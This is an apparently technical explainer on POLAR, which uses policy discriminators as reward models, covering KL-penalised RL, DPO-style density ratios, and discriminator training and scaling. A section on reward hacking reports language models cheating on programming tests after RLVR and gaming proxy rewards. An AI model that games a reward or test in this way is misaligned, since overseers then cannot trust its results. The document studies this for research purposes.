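# Policy discriminators as reward models: scoring a language model by its closeness to a target policy

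## Background: how language models are trained from rewards

A policy discriminator is a model that estimates whether two texts came from the same language model. Researchers use discriminators to train a language model by choosing another model whose behaviour they want to copy and rewarding answers that resemble that model's. The main system of this kind is POLAR, which Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) offered in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* as an alternative to the usual source of reward, a model that predicts which of two answers people prefer. Both approaches belong to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out behaviours, each behaviour gets a numerical score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

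In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt x, and the policy π gives every possible response τ a probability π(τ|x). A trajectory is one complete response sampled from that distribution. In robotics, a trajectory is a long chain of states and actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that for language models a trajectory is usually a single step, in which the prompt comes from a dataset, the whole response counts as one action, and one reward covers all of it.

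### From imitation to reward

Pretraining on web text teaches a model to continue text, not to answer questions. In Lambert's example, Meta's pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base receives the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about executive orders, internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Developers correct this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce given responses token by token. A token is a word or a piece of one.

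Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model to imitate fixed examples. Reinforcement learning trains the model, called the policy, on its own responses and needs only a score for each. The score often comes from a reward model, which is trained to assign a number to a response. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by adding a small layer that turns the model's final internal state into a single value.

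*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes the three-step recipe that made training from rewards standard: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training a reward model on human comparisons, and reinforcement learning against that reward model. Labellers preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

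The last step almost never maximises the reward alone. It maximises

E[ r(x, τ) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x) )

where r is the reward, E is the average over prompts and over trajectories that π samples, and π₀ is the initial policy, typically the model as SFT left it. The second term is the KL penalty, a charge for moving away from π₀. Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average, over responses sampled from the new policy, of log π(τ|x) − log π₀(τ|x). It is zero when the two policies agree. The developer picks β: a large value holds the policy near its starting point, a small one leaves it free to chase reward.

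If the initial policy gave a stock answer with probability 1 in 100 and the trained policy always gives it, the divergence is the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.46, so the change improves the objective only if it raises the average reward by more than that. The penalty is large where the trained policy puts probability on responses that the initial policy hardly ever gave, but a response that the trained policy no longer gives adds nothing to the sum directly.

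Three methods for maximising reward recur in the literature on policy discriminators. PPO, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), raises the probability of responses that score better than expected, but clips the objective so that changing a probability beyond a set ratio in one update doesn't improve it further. GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline, so it doesn't need the second large network that PPO uses to predict expected reward. In best-of-N selection, the model produces N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the model's weights.

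SFT can already copy a good model's answers, but rewards are still useful, partly because the two methods generalise differently. Lambert describes a street-navigation experiment in which Chu and colleagues trained a model on absolute directions (north, east) and tested it on relative ones (left, right). Accuracy per step on the relative directions started at 80.8%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8%, while SFT lowered it to 1.3%. This was one task with a well-suited reward, so the result doesn't show that every reward would beat imitation.

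### Turning comparisons into scores

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to mark each out of ten. The standard way to get from such choices to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It supposes that each item has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a judge preferring item i to item j depends only on the gap between the scores:

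P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

The right-hand side is the logistic function. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Scores of 5 and 4 give the same prediction as scores of −2 and −3, so a score is meaningful only when compared with another score on the same prompt.

To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of responses in which someone has marked one as chosen and the other as rejected. They then minimise the Bradley-Terry loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that choice. The loss is about 0.31 if the model scores the chosen response 1 point higher than the rejected one, and about 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower. Training reduces the loss by raising the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's.

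The formula does not require a person to supply the ordering. Dou and colleagues call the usual approach absolute preference, because the reward model rates each response by itself as good or bad. For POLAR, they keep the same loss but use a different kind of pair.

### Three sources of reward on one prompt

A language model might be given the prompt "A train leaves at 14:10 and arrives at 16:45. How long is the journey? Explain it to a ten-year-old." One response counts forward in easy jumps to 15:00, 16:00 and then 16:45, while another subtracts the times in a single line. Both give 2 hours 35 minutes.

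When the reward comes from human preference, an annotator reads both responses and picks the better one, say the first. A reward model trained on many such choices can then score new responses to new prompts without an annotator. But the labels are slow and expensive to collect in quantity, and the method lacks training data where nobody has compared responses of the relevant kind or where annotators cannot tell which response is better.

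A verifier is a program or rule that checks whether a response is correct. Here it would return 1 if the response contains "2 hours 35 minutes" or an equivalent, and 0 otherwise. It needs a known answer or another test that a machine can run, such as executing code. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, has become a standard stage in training models to reason. But the verifier gives both of our responses a 1, although one is much better suited to a child. Dou and colleagues point to writing and translation as fields where adequate rules are hard to write in advance.

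The remaining source is comparison with a target policy, the policy whose behaviour the developer wants to match. The target policy might be a stronger model or a good teacher, and its response to the train question serves as the reference. A discriminator takes in the prompt, the reference and the candidate (the response to be scored), and returns a higher number the more the candidate seems to come from the same policy as the reference. If the reference counts forward in easy jumps, the first response should outscore the second, and nobody has to write down what makes an explanation suitable for a ten-year-old. The method requires a trained discriminator and a reference for each prompt. It cannot be used when no available person or model can give an example of the wanted behaviour, as with an unsolved mathematics problem, even if a proof would be easy to check once found.

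Developers combine these sources. According to Lambert, the last training stage of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, used verifiers on reasoning problems and preference-based reward models for general conversation.

### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

Whatever its source, the reward is a proxy for what the developer wants. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. If the verifier in the train example only searched for the right phrase, a response that listed every duration from one minute to three hours would pass.

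*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) formalises the point. Each response has a fixed correctness, 0 or 1, and the verifier separately accepts or rejects it. Training maximises the probability of acceptance, so an accepted incorrect response receives the same reward as an accepted correct one. The problem also occurs in practice. *Countdown-Code* (2026) followed several small open models through RLVR and then tested them on LeetCode programming problems, which were outside their training tasks. Among the solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated reached 14% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 10% for two other models. The shares were higher on HumanEval, an easier set of problems, so the lower figures on LeetCode probably reflect the difficulty of cheating there more than a weaker tendency to cheat.

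A learned reward model fails more gradually. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and measured how the gold model scored them.

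The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed d(a − b·d) under best-of-N selection and d(a − b·log d) under reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and the constants a and b depend on the proxy. Under best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at d = a/b. Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so their curves turned down later. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to N = 60,000.

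Any proxy contains noise, so selecting for a high score partly selects for responses whose noise happens to raise their score. If the noise is well behaved, this makes the true gain smaller than the apparent one but never negative, so it cannot explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to policies that drift away from the responses on which the reward model was trained. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may score longer answers higher at any length, and optimisation then leads the policy to write answers far longer than anyone wants.

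The KL penalty is the standard guard against this drift, but "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that it had little effect beyond that of stopping training early. At a given divergence from the initial policy, runs with the penalty had a higher proxy score but no measurably better gold score. The paper cautions that this result may depend heavily on training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same shape in methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Gao's reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well when quality was measured by GPT-4's verdicts. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each further round helps less.

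Gao and colleagues had no clean law for how much preference data it takes to raise the peak, though they saw almost no learning below about 2,000 comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the achievable gain grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. The argument treats the true quality of each response as an independent draw from a bell curve. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about the others. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of those 2M, and the expected maximum of n such draws grows only as √(2 log n). A limit on K caps the gain in a similar way, because a policy that stays close to its starting point can only modestly increase the probability of the best responses. The KL budget should therefore grow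 with the logarithm of the amount of data. A larger budget risks over-optimisation, and a smaller one wastes labels.

They tested the dependence on M, the number of comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. M ranged from 600 to 300,000, a 500-fold increase over which √log M rises by about 40%. A curve based on √log M fitted the peak gold scores closely (R² of 0.97 to 0.99 with noiseless labels), far better than growth in proportion to M or √M. The evidence for √log M over log M is weaker. The two were statistically indistinguishable for the smallest proxy, and log M fitted very slightly better with noisy labels. Both forms imply steeply diminishing returns to more labels.

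Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses that a fixed model had already produced, and left policy training and human preferences to future work. Gao and colleagues did train policies, but their gold standard was also a model. Neither experiment measures the further gap between what annotators choose and what people want.

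## How a target policy defines a reward

For any reward, an exact formula gives the policy that maximises the objective combining that reward with a KL penalty. A developer can also choose a target policy and solve the same formula for a reward that leads to it.

### From a reward to the best policy

For a single prompt x, the objective is a sum over all possible responses:

Σ π(τ|x) · [ r(x, τ) − β log( π(τ|x) / π₀(τ|x) ) ]

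Since r equals β log exp(r/β), the two terms in the bracket combine into one logarithm:

−β · Σ π(τ|x) · log( π(τ|x) / [ π₀(τ|x) · exp(r(x, τ)/β) ] )

This would be a KL divergence if the quantities π₀ · exp(r/β) summed to 1 over all responses. Dividing them by their sum, Z(x), turns them into a proper policy:

πᵣ(τ|x) = π₀(τ|x) · exp(r(x, τ)/β) / Z(x)

The objective then becomes

β log Z(x) − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ πᵣ(·|x) )

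Z(x) depends on the reward and the initial policy but not on π, so training can only affect the second term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best policy is πᵣ.

The best policy, πᵣ, multiplies each response's probability under the initial policy by exp(r/β), then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to 1. If two responses start out equally likely and one has a reward β higher, it ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other. Developers can't compute Z(x) exactly for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible text, so they approximate πᵣ by training.

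Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the initial policy as a prior belief, exp(r/β) as evidence and πᵣ as the updated belief. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out the proof in the form above. On this view, a developer can fail by specifying the wrong target distribution or by approximating the right one badly. The view also explains the purpose of the KL penalty, without which the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

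### From a policy back to a reward

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, credit the closed form to earlier work and solve it for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, τ) = β log( πᵣ(τ|x) / π₀(τ|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The fraction is a density ratio, the probability of a response under one policy divided by its probability under another. The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding such a constant changes neither the best policy nor the preferences that the Bradley-Terry model predicts, so the last term can be dropped. They also prove that every reward has an equivalent in this shorter form if the initial policy gives every response a positive probability.

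Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses this result to learn from human preferences without a separate reward model. It replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss with the log ratio and trains the policy directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. A developer who already has a target policy π* can simply set the reward to β log(π*/π₀).

This reward is positive for responses that the target policy gives more often than the initial policy does, and negative for those it gives less often. A response that is common under the target can therefore get a negative reward, for example if the target gives it 30% of the time and the initial policy gives it 60% of the time.

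The positive-probability condition also matters in practice. Language models give almost any text some probability, but a response with a probability of one in a billion will not appear among the training samples. The policy therefore never receives the reward for that response, even though the reward may be large and correct.

### Overshooting the target

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The initial policy gives each half the time, and the target gives A 80% of the time. Let the reward be the plain log ratio, without the factor β. It is log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47, for A and log(0.2/0.5), or about −0.92, for B. The closed form then gives the result of training at each strength of penalty:

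| β | Share of answer A after training | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 94% | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | 0.47 |

The trained policy matches the target only when β = 1. A stronger penalty (β > 1) stops it short of the target, and a weaker one (β < 1) lets it overshoot, even though the reward contains no error. The average reward keeps rising as the policy moves past the target, so a developer who watched only that number would see steady improvement. The result depends on the size of the reward relative to the penalty, so multiplying the reward by β would recover the target in every row.

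Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, give the general rule. If λ stands for 1/β, the best policy satisfies, up to a constant for each prompt,

log π = λ log π* + (1 − λ) log π₀

The result lies between the initial policy and the target when λ is below 1, and past the target in the same direction when λ is above 1. At λ = 1 the initial policy drops out of the formula, and the objective is to minimise KL( π ‖ π* ). *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) derives the same rule for choosing each successive token.

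Overshooting can be deliberate. Yang and colleagues studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes responses and learns from the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to each token in them. Their student was a version of Qwen3-4B, and they trained the same model with a verifier to make a mathematics teacher. On four sets of competition problems, the student initially averaged 15.4% and the teacher 46.0%. Distillation with λ = 1 raised the student to 46.5%, and overshooting with λ = 1.25 raised it to 48.0%. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the teacher only to 46.9%. At λ = 1.5, training could become unstable and accuracy could fall. Yang and colleagues suggest that some tokens had excessively large log ratios and that the student was optimizing for those, which would be reward hacking against a reward computed from actual probabilities. Responses also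 grew longer as λ rose.

The gain at λ = 1.25 probably comes partly from how the teacher was trained. The teacher differed from the student because it had been trained to give correct answers, so moving further in that direction produced more correct answers, at least up to a point. If a target differs from the initial policy mainly in style, the same amplification would exaggerate the style.

Overshooting is riskier when some responses are rare. Suppose the initial policy gives some odd response once in 10,000 times and the target gives it once in 100. The density ratio is 100, which the closed form squares at β = 0.5, so the trained policy gives the odd response about half the time. Fang, Wang and Pei (2026) show in *D²-OPD* that a small error in the reward can also cause trouble. Even when the error is small on average over the teacher's own choices, a fixed λ can put substantial probability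 on tokens that the teacher rarely predicts. They therefore limit the KL divergence between the overshot distribution and the teacher's at each token. In a distillation from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-4B-Base, their full method, which also changes the direction of the overshoot and the training loss, scored 9.45 points above the strongest alternative they tested.

A learned score has no natural scale from which a developer could choose β. For POLAR's reinforcement-learning runs, Dou and colleagues list learning rates and batch sizes and otherwise generally follow the recommended settings of the training software OpenRLHF. None of these settings ties β to the scale of the scores.

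### What can serve as a target

Any source of responses can be a target policy, since the definition requires only a probability for each response to each prompt. The simplest target is a single stronger model. Human writers can also be the target, and *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) is one of several works that treat a dataset of expert demonstrations as behaviour to match. A preference dataset can supply a target too. *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (2025) treats the chosen responses as samples from an unknown distribution and trains the policy towards that distribution.

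A target can also be a mixture of policies. For POLAR's reinforcement-learning runs, Dou and colleagues assembled 1.25 million prompts and took a reference for each from GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3, picked at random. If each model is equally likely to be picked, the target's probability for a response is the average of the four models' probabilities. A policy that matched this target exactly would switch between the four models' ways of answering rather than blend them. Suppose two of the models explained the train journey by counting forward and two by subtraction. The target would then use each method half the time, so a good explanation by counting forward would be compared with a subtraction reference in half of the draws. Dou and colleagues suggest that using several references per prompt could reduce this kind of variation in the reward.

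Developers rarely know a target's probabilities. A human writer can't list them, and for models, Yang and colleagues note that getting a teacher's full output distribution is often expensive or impossible, so most distillation uses only the text the teacher writes. One reference per prompt gives little information about a distribution. In the example above, a single sample from the target would be A four times in five, but seeing A would not show whether the target gives A 80% of the time or always.

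A discriminator can estimate the density ratio from samples alone. Suppose it sees equal numbers of responses from the target and from the initial policy and estimates the probability D that a given response came from the target. The best possible estimate is

D(τ) = π*(τ|x) / ( π*(τ|x) + π₀(τ|x) )

and D/(1 − D) is then exactly the density ratio. For answer A, D is 0.8/1.3, or about 0.62, and D/(1 − D) is 1.6, the same as 0.8/0.5. *Ultra-Fast Language Generation via Discrete Diffusion Divergence Instruct* (2025) uses this fact to train a fast student model from a slower teacher when it is impractical to compute either model's probabilities, with log(D/(1 − D)) as the reward. Such a discriminator is fitted to one particular pair of policies. If either policy changes, the old estimates no longer apply.

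### The argument for a general policy discriminator

Dou and colleagues wanted a discriminator that would work for any pair of policies. One reason they give is that every standard for ranking responses has an opposite that reverses the order, so nobody could train a reward model on every standard in turn. Their mathematical argument has five steps.

1. Reinforcement learning maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the initial policy.
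2. The best policy for that objective is the initial policy times exp(r/β), rescaled.
3. The reward is therefore β times the log density ratio of the best policy to the initial policy, plus a constant for each prompt.
4. Without the constant, the average of this reward over the best policy's own responses is β · KL( π* ‖ π₀ ), which is zero when the two policies coincide.
5. A reward model can therefore serve as a measure of the difference between two policies. Given a candidate from the policy in training and a reference from the target, it returns a score r(τ, τ*|x), and the average of that score over both kinds of sample stands for the difference between the policies.

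The first three steps are the derivation already given, and they hold exactly if the initial policy gives every response a positive probability. However, π* is the best policy for a given reward in the mathematics, while in the training runs it is whatever produced the references. The references came from four commercial and open models, which are at most a stand-in for the best policy.

The fourth step is also correct, but its divergence is between the target and the initial policy, neither of which changes during training. In the two-answer example, it stays at 0.19 however well training goes. The divergence between the current policy and the target falls to zero as the policy approaches its target, but it does not appear in the fourth step.

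The fifth step is an analogy, because the first four steps don't show that a score like POLAR's would equal the log density ratio. The identity computes the reward for one response from its probabilities under a fixed initial policy and a target policy. POLAR computes its score from two sampled responses, without using their probabilities or the initial policy. Dou and colleagues also describe the average score as a measure of difference, but they train the model to score similar pairs higher, so the sign has to be reversed.

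Suppose a simple score is 1 when the candidate and the reference are the same answer and 0 otherwise. Against a target that gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, A scores 0.8 on average and B scores 0.2. With β = 1, a policy that starts at 50/50 ends at 65% A, short of the target. A policy that starts at 80/20 already matches the target, so the log ratio is zero for both answers and the density-ratio reward would leave the policy unchanged, but the matching score moves it to 88% A. POLAR's score is far richer than this, but it could recover a target exactly only if its average over the target's references equalled β log(π*/π₀) plus a constant. A score that does not depend on π₀ cannot meet that condition for every starting policy.

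The identity still supports the weaker claim that choosing a target policy specifies behaviour as completely as writing a reward does. Given β and an initial policy with full coverage, each reward has one optimal policy, and each target policy is optimal for one reward, apart from constants. Experiments are needed to show whether a trained similarity score usefully moves a policy towards the target, which it could do without reproducing the target's exact probabilities.

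### Matching by reward and matching by imitation

A developer who has samples from the target could use them for SFT instead. With unlimited samples and a model flexible enough to fit any distribution, SFT would reach the same policy as training on the exact density-ratio reward. Until they reach it, the two methods penalise different errors. As Korbak and colleagues explain, SFT minimises KL( π* ‖ π ), an average over the target's responses, while KL-penalised reinforcement learning minimises KL( π ‖ π* ), an average over the policy's own responses.

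For the 80/20 target, a policy that always answers A has an infinite divergence by the first measure, because it never gives B, but a divergence of only 0.22 by the second. A policy that answers A 60% of the time, B 15% and a third answer, C, 25% has a divergence of 0.29 by the first measure but an infinite one by the second, because the target never gives C. SFT therefore puts more weight on covering everything the target does, while reward-based matching puts more weight on avoiding what the target would not do. A small model that cannot copy the whole distribution has to either miss some of what the target does or do some things the target would not.

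Training on the policy's own responses also corrects the mistakes it actually makes. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) warns that simple imitation creates a mismatch between the demonstrations and what the policy later writes on its own. In Yang and colleagues' experiments with a larger Qwen3 teacher, SFT on the teacher's responses raised a 4-billion-parameter student from 15.4% to 35.1% on the four sets of mathematics problems, while on-policy distillation raised it to 42.6%. Distillation had an advantage in this comparison because it used the teacher's probability for every token, while SFT used only the text. Dou and colleagues compared SFT and reinforcement learning on the same references and also found that reinforcement learning did better.

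SFT has an advantage with behaviour that the policy rarely shows. In Fang and colleagues' token-level comparison of the two divergences, minimising KL( π* ‖ π ) still pushes strongly towards a token that the target favours when the policy's probability for it is close to zero, whereas the push from KL( π ‖ π* ) vanishes. SFT also gives a signal at every token, while a discriminator that scores whole responses gives one number per response.

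SFT also involves a reward. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that token-level SFT is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from expert behaviour, and recovers a reward for each token from the finished model. A more practical difference between SFT and a discriminator is how they treat a response that is worded differently from the reference. If the reference for the train question counts forward in easy jumps, SFT raises the probability of that exact text and affects other wordings only indirectly. A discriminator can give a high score to another explanation that counts forward in different words, if it has learned to recognise both as coming from the same policy.

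## Training a model to tell identical policies from different ones

In POLAR (Policy Discriminative Learning), Dou and colleagues train the discriminator in two stages. Pre-training uses text written by language models, labeled only with the model that wrote it. Fine-tuning uses a much smaller set of responses that people have ranked. Language models go through a similar sequence, with a long stage on text that is easy to collect and then a short one on examples that take more work to produce.

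### Learning from authorship

To make a pre-training example, Dou and colleagues start with a passage from the kind of corpus developers use to pretrain language models.

1. They keep a random opening segment of the passage, between 1 and 1,024 tokens long, and discard the rest. This segment is the prefix.
2. They draw two different policies at random from a pool.
3. The first policy continues the prefix twice. One continuation becomes the reference and the other becomes the positive.
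4. The second policy continues the prefix once, which gives the negative.
5. The discriminator scores the positive against the reference and the negative against the same reference. Training pushes the first score above the second.

The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss from ordinary reward modelling, applied to pairs of texts:

loss = −log σ( r(p, A₁, A₂) − r(p, A₁, B₁) )

Here p is the prefix, A₁ is the reference, A₂ is the positive, B₁ is the negative, and σ is the logistic function.

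Suppose the prefix is the opening of a news report about a flood, and the two open models drawn are Qwen2-7B and Yi-6B. Qwen2-7B writes two continuations and Yi-6B writes one. If the discriminator scores the two Qwen continuations 1.2 as a pair and the mixed pair, with one continuation from each model, 0.4, the loss is about 0.37. Equal scores would give a loss of 0.69, the same as guessing, and swapping the two scores would give 1.17.

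All three continuations follow the same prefix, so their subject matter does little to distinguish them. The positive is also a fresh sample, not a copy of the reference. To lower the loss, the discriminator has to detect features that two samples from one model tend to share and samples from different models tend not to. These could be vocabulary, sentence length, repetitiveness or factual knowledge, and the loss does not favour any of them over the others.

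POLAR compares two texts without naming the policies that wrote them, so it can at least produce a score for a pair of models that were absent from its training. Dou and colleagues rely on this when they use it in reinforcement learning. A classifier that assigned each text to one model in the pool would have no output for a model released later.

### The policy pool

The pool has 184 members. There are 53 open base models, which only continue text, and 53 open chat models, which are trained to follow instructions. The other 78 are checkpoints of one base model, InternLM3-8B, saved at different points in its training. The base and chat models come mainly from the Llama, Qwen, Yi, ChatGLM, DeepSeek, Gemma and InternLM families and range from about 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

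The checkpoints make up a large share of the policies that continue text. If the draws were uniform over the 131 base models and checkpoints, about 35% of the pairs would have paired two InternLM3 checkpoints. The two policies in such a pair differ only in how much training they have had, and they can be very hard to tell apart, especially when they are close together in training. Dou and colleagues added the checkpoints to make the pool more diverse and to cover a broader range of distributions.

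The policies generated a total of 3.6 trillion tokens. No continuation is longer than 4,096 tokens, so they make up well over 100 million examples. The base models and checkpoints generated 3.56 trillion tokens, and the chat models generated the other 0.04 trillion in response to prompts from instruction datasets. About 99% of the pre-training data is therefore continuations of ordinary text, although developers use the finished model to score answers to instructions.

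The pool excludes GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which later supply references in reinforcement learning. It includes three of the four policies that Dou and colleagues train with POLAR: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The fourth, InternLM3-8B-Instruct, is absent, but the 78 checkpoints come from the base model of the same name. So the discriminator has to generalise to references from new models, but its training already covered the starting point of most of the policies it scores. A policy from an unfamiliar family would be a harder test.

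### Sampling and cleaning the text

Temperature is a setting that controls how random a language model's sampling is. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each token with the probability it computed. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely tokens, and higher ones give more of it to unlikely tokens.

When Dou and colleagues sampled at a low temperature, the texts differed too little for this kind of training to work well. This is probably because models trained on similar web text often agree on the most probable next word and differ mainly in the less probable choices. A high temperature introduced biases and made the samples less typical of the policy. The team settled on a temperature of 1.0. At each step, the model chose only among the most probable tokens that together held 90% of the probability, up to a maximum of 50 tokens.

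The discriminator partly learns to recognise sampling settings such as temperature, because changing the temperature changes the same model's distribution of responses. A discriminator trained at one setting might treat a change of setting as a change of policy.

Some models fell into loops, repeating the same passage. Dou and colleagues shortened the repetitions but didn't remove them, because a tendency to loop is a real characteristic of a policy. They also trimmed unfinished endings, because many long continuations were cut off mid-sentence at the 4,096-token limit.

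### From three texts to one number

Like an ordinary reward model, the discriminator is a language model with a small added layer that produces the score. Dou and colleagues give POLAR a single input sequence made of the prompt, the reference, a separator, the prompt again, the candidate and a closing marker. The added layer computes the score from the model's internal state at the closing marker.

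The reference comes first in the sequence, so POLAR can use it while processing every token of the candidate. For example, it can compare the candidate's third step directly with the reference's third step, if training has taught it to. A simpler design would convert each text separately into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measure how close the two lists are, but it would have to compress each text before comparing them. POLAR's input is roughly twice as long as an ordinary reward model's when the reference and the candidate are of similar length.

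Dou and colleagues initialised both sizes of POLAR, with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters, from InternLM2.5 models and then trained them for one pass over the POLAR data. The 7-billion-parameter starting model had already trained on 4 trillion tokens of ordinary text, so the 3.6 trillion tokens of discrimination training nearly doubled its total. The smaller discriminator trained on 0.94 trillion tokens.

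| | POLAR-1.8B | POLAR-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training tokens | 0.94 trillion | 3.6 trillion |
| Nvidia H800 GPUs | 320 | 912 |
| Pre-training time | 57 hours | 175 hours |
| GPU-hours | about 18,000 | about 160,000 |

For comparison, one of Dou and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs on a policy of 7 or 8 billion parameters took 32 of the same GPUs for about 48 hours, or roughly 1,500 GPU-hours. Pre-training POLAR-7B therefore took about as many GPU-hours as 100 such runs. Developers can download the finished model instead of repeating the pre-training. The GPU-hours in the table cover only training the discriminator, not generating the text from the policies. Dou and colleagues expect preparing data this way to cost considerably more than preparing it for an ordinary language model.

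POLAR's learning rate and batch size were extrapolated from experiments on smaller models. In the fit, the best learning rate hardly changed with the size of the discriminator. It fell with the amount of data the starting model had already been trained on, and rose with the amount of discrimination data. POLAR-7B used a learning rate of 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 4,343.

### How the loss falls with scale

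Pre-training loss in language models tends to fall smoothly as the models grow, and this lets developers forecast the benefit of a larger model before they pay for it. Dou and colleagues looked for the same pattern in POLAR. They trained five discriminators of 50 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 54 billion tokens and measured the loss on examples held out from training. The results fitted

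L = 0.9 · N^−0.0425

where L is the validation loss and N is the number of parameters. The fit had an R² of 0.989, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

The exponent is small, so ten times the parameters reduces the loss by about 9% (10^−0.0425 ≈ 0.907). If N counts individual parameters, the formula gives a loss of about 0.42 at 50 million parameters and 0.37 at 1 billion. A discriminator that always gave the right pair a 69% probability would also have a loss of 0.37, so even the largest of the five was often unsure or wrong. Some uncertainty is unavoidable because two different models sometimes write continuations that could have come from either.

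A second fit relates the loss to training compute, C:

L = 2.4 · C^−0.0342

Here ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 7.6%, and R² is 0.991.

These fits support the claim that larger discriminators do better at the pre-training task, at least up to 1 billion parameters, but they are weaker evidence for the exact shape of the curve. The loss falls by only about 12% across the whole range of sizes, so a straight line in log N would fit almost as well. The curve also may not extend to POLAR-7B, which is seven times the size of the largest model in the fit and had about 67 times as much data. A pure power law cannot hold indefinitely, because its loss approaches zero, while pairs that nobody could tell apart will always contribute some loss.

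The quantity on the left is the loss at telling identical policies from different ones, so the fits don't give the rate at which preference accuracy or the quality of a trained policy improves. POLAR-1.8B and POLAR-7B predicted human preferences about equally well, although POLAR-7B was better for training policies.

### Fine-tuning on human rankings

After pre-training, a high score means roughly that two texts seem to come from the same policy. This is usually not enough for a developer, because a good policy also produces bad responses, and those come from the same policy as its good ones. The second stage is meant to make the score follow human judgement.

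Dou and colleagues collected 150,000 prompts with three responses each. Most of the prompts came from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two public datasets of preference comparisons, and a smaller number came from real users of online chat platforms. Company staff with relevant expertise ranked the three responses from best to worst. With A as the best, B as the second and C as the worst, the loss is

loss = −log σ( r(p, A, B) − r(p, A, C) )

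This loss has the same form as the pre-training loss, with the best response as the reference, the second-best as the positive and the worst as the negative. Dou and colleagues justify this by treating the three responses as if they came from three policies that meet human standards to different degrees. The best response then represents an imagined policy that always answers that well. For example, if the responses to a request for a bedtime story are a charming story, a dull one and one that ignores the child's age, the discriminator learns to score the dull story as closer to the charming one than the unsuitable story is.

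Fine-tuning makes one pass over 150,000 examples in batches of 320, or about 470 updates. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this took around half an hour on 16 H800 GPUs, or about 8 GPU-hours, compared with 160,000 for pretraining. The 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted human choices less accurately without fine-tuning.

Dou and colleagues give two conflicting descriptions of the data for this stage. In the main text, one policy generates all three responses to a prompt. In the appendix, a prompt from a public dataset comes with two responses, and a model picked at random from the four that later supply references writes the third. For prompts from real users, the three responses come from models in the pool or from those same four.

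What the discriminator could learn depends on whether the three responses came from one policy or several. If one policy wrote them all, the discriminator can't use authorship to predict the ranking and has to find the differences that mattered to the annotators. If a recent strong model wrote one and older models wrote the other two, annotators may often have ranked the strong model's response first, making it the reference. Training on such examples could help in reinforcement learning, where developers use POLAR in a similar way, but the discriminator could also rely more on the recognisable habits of particular models.

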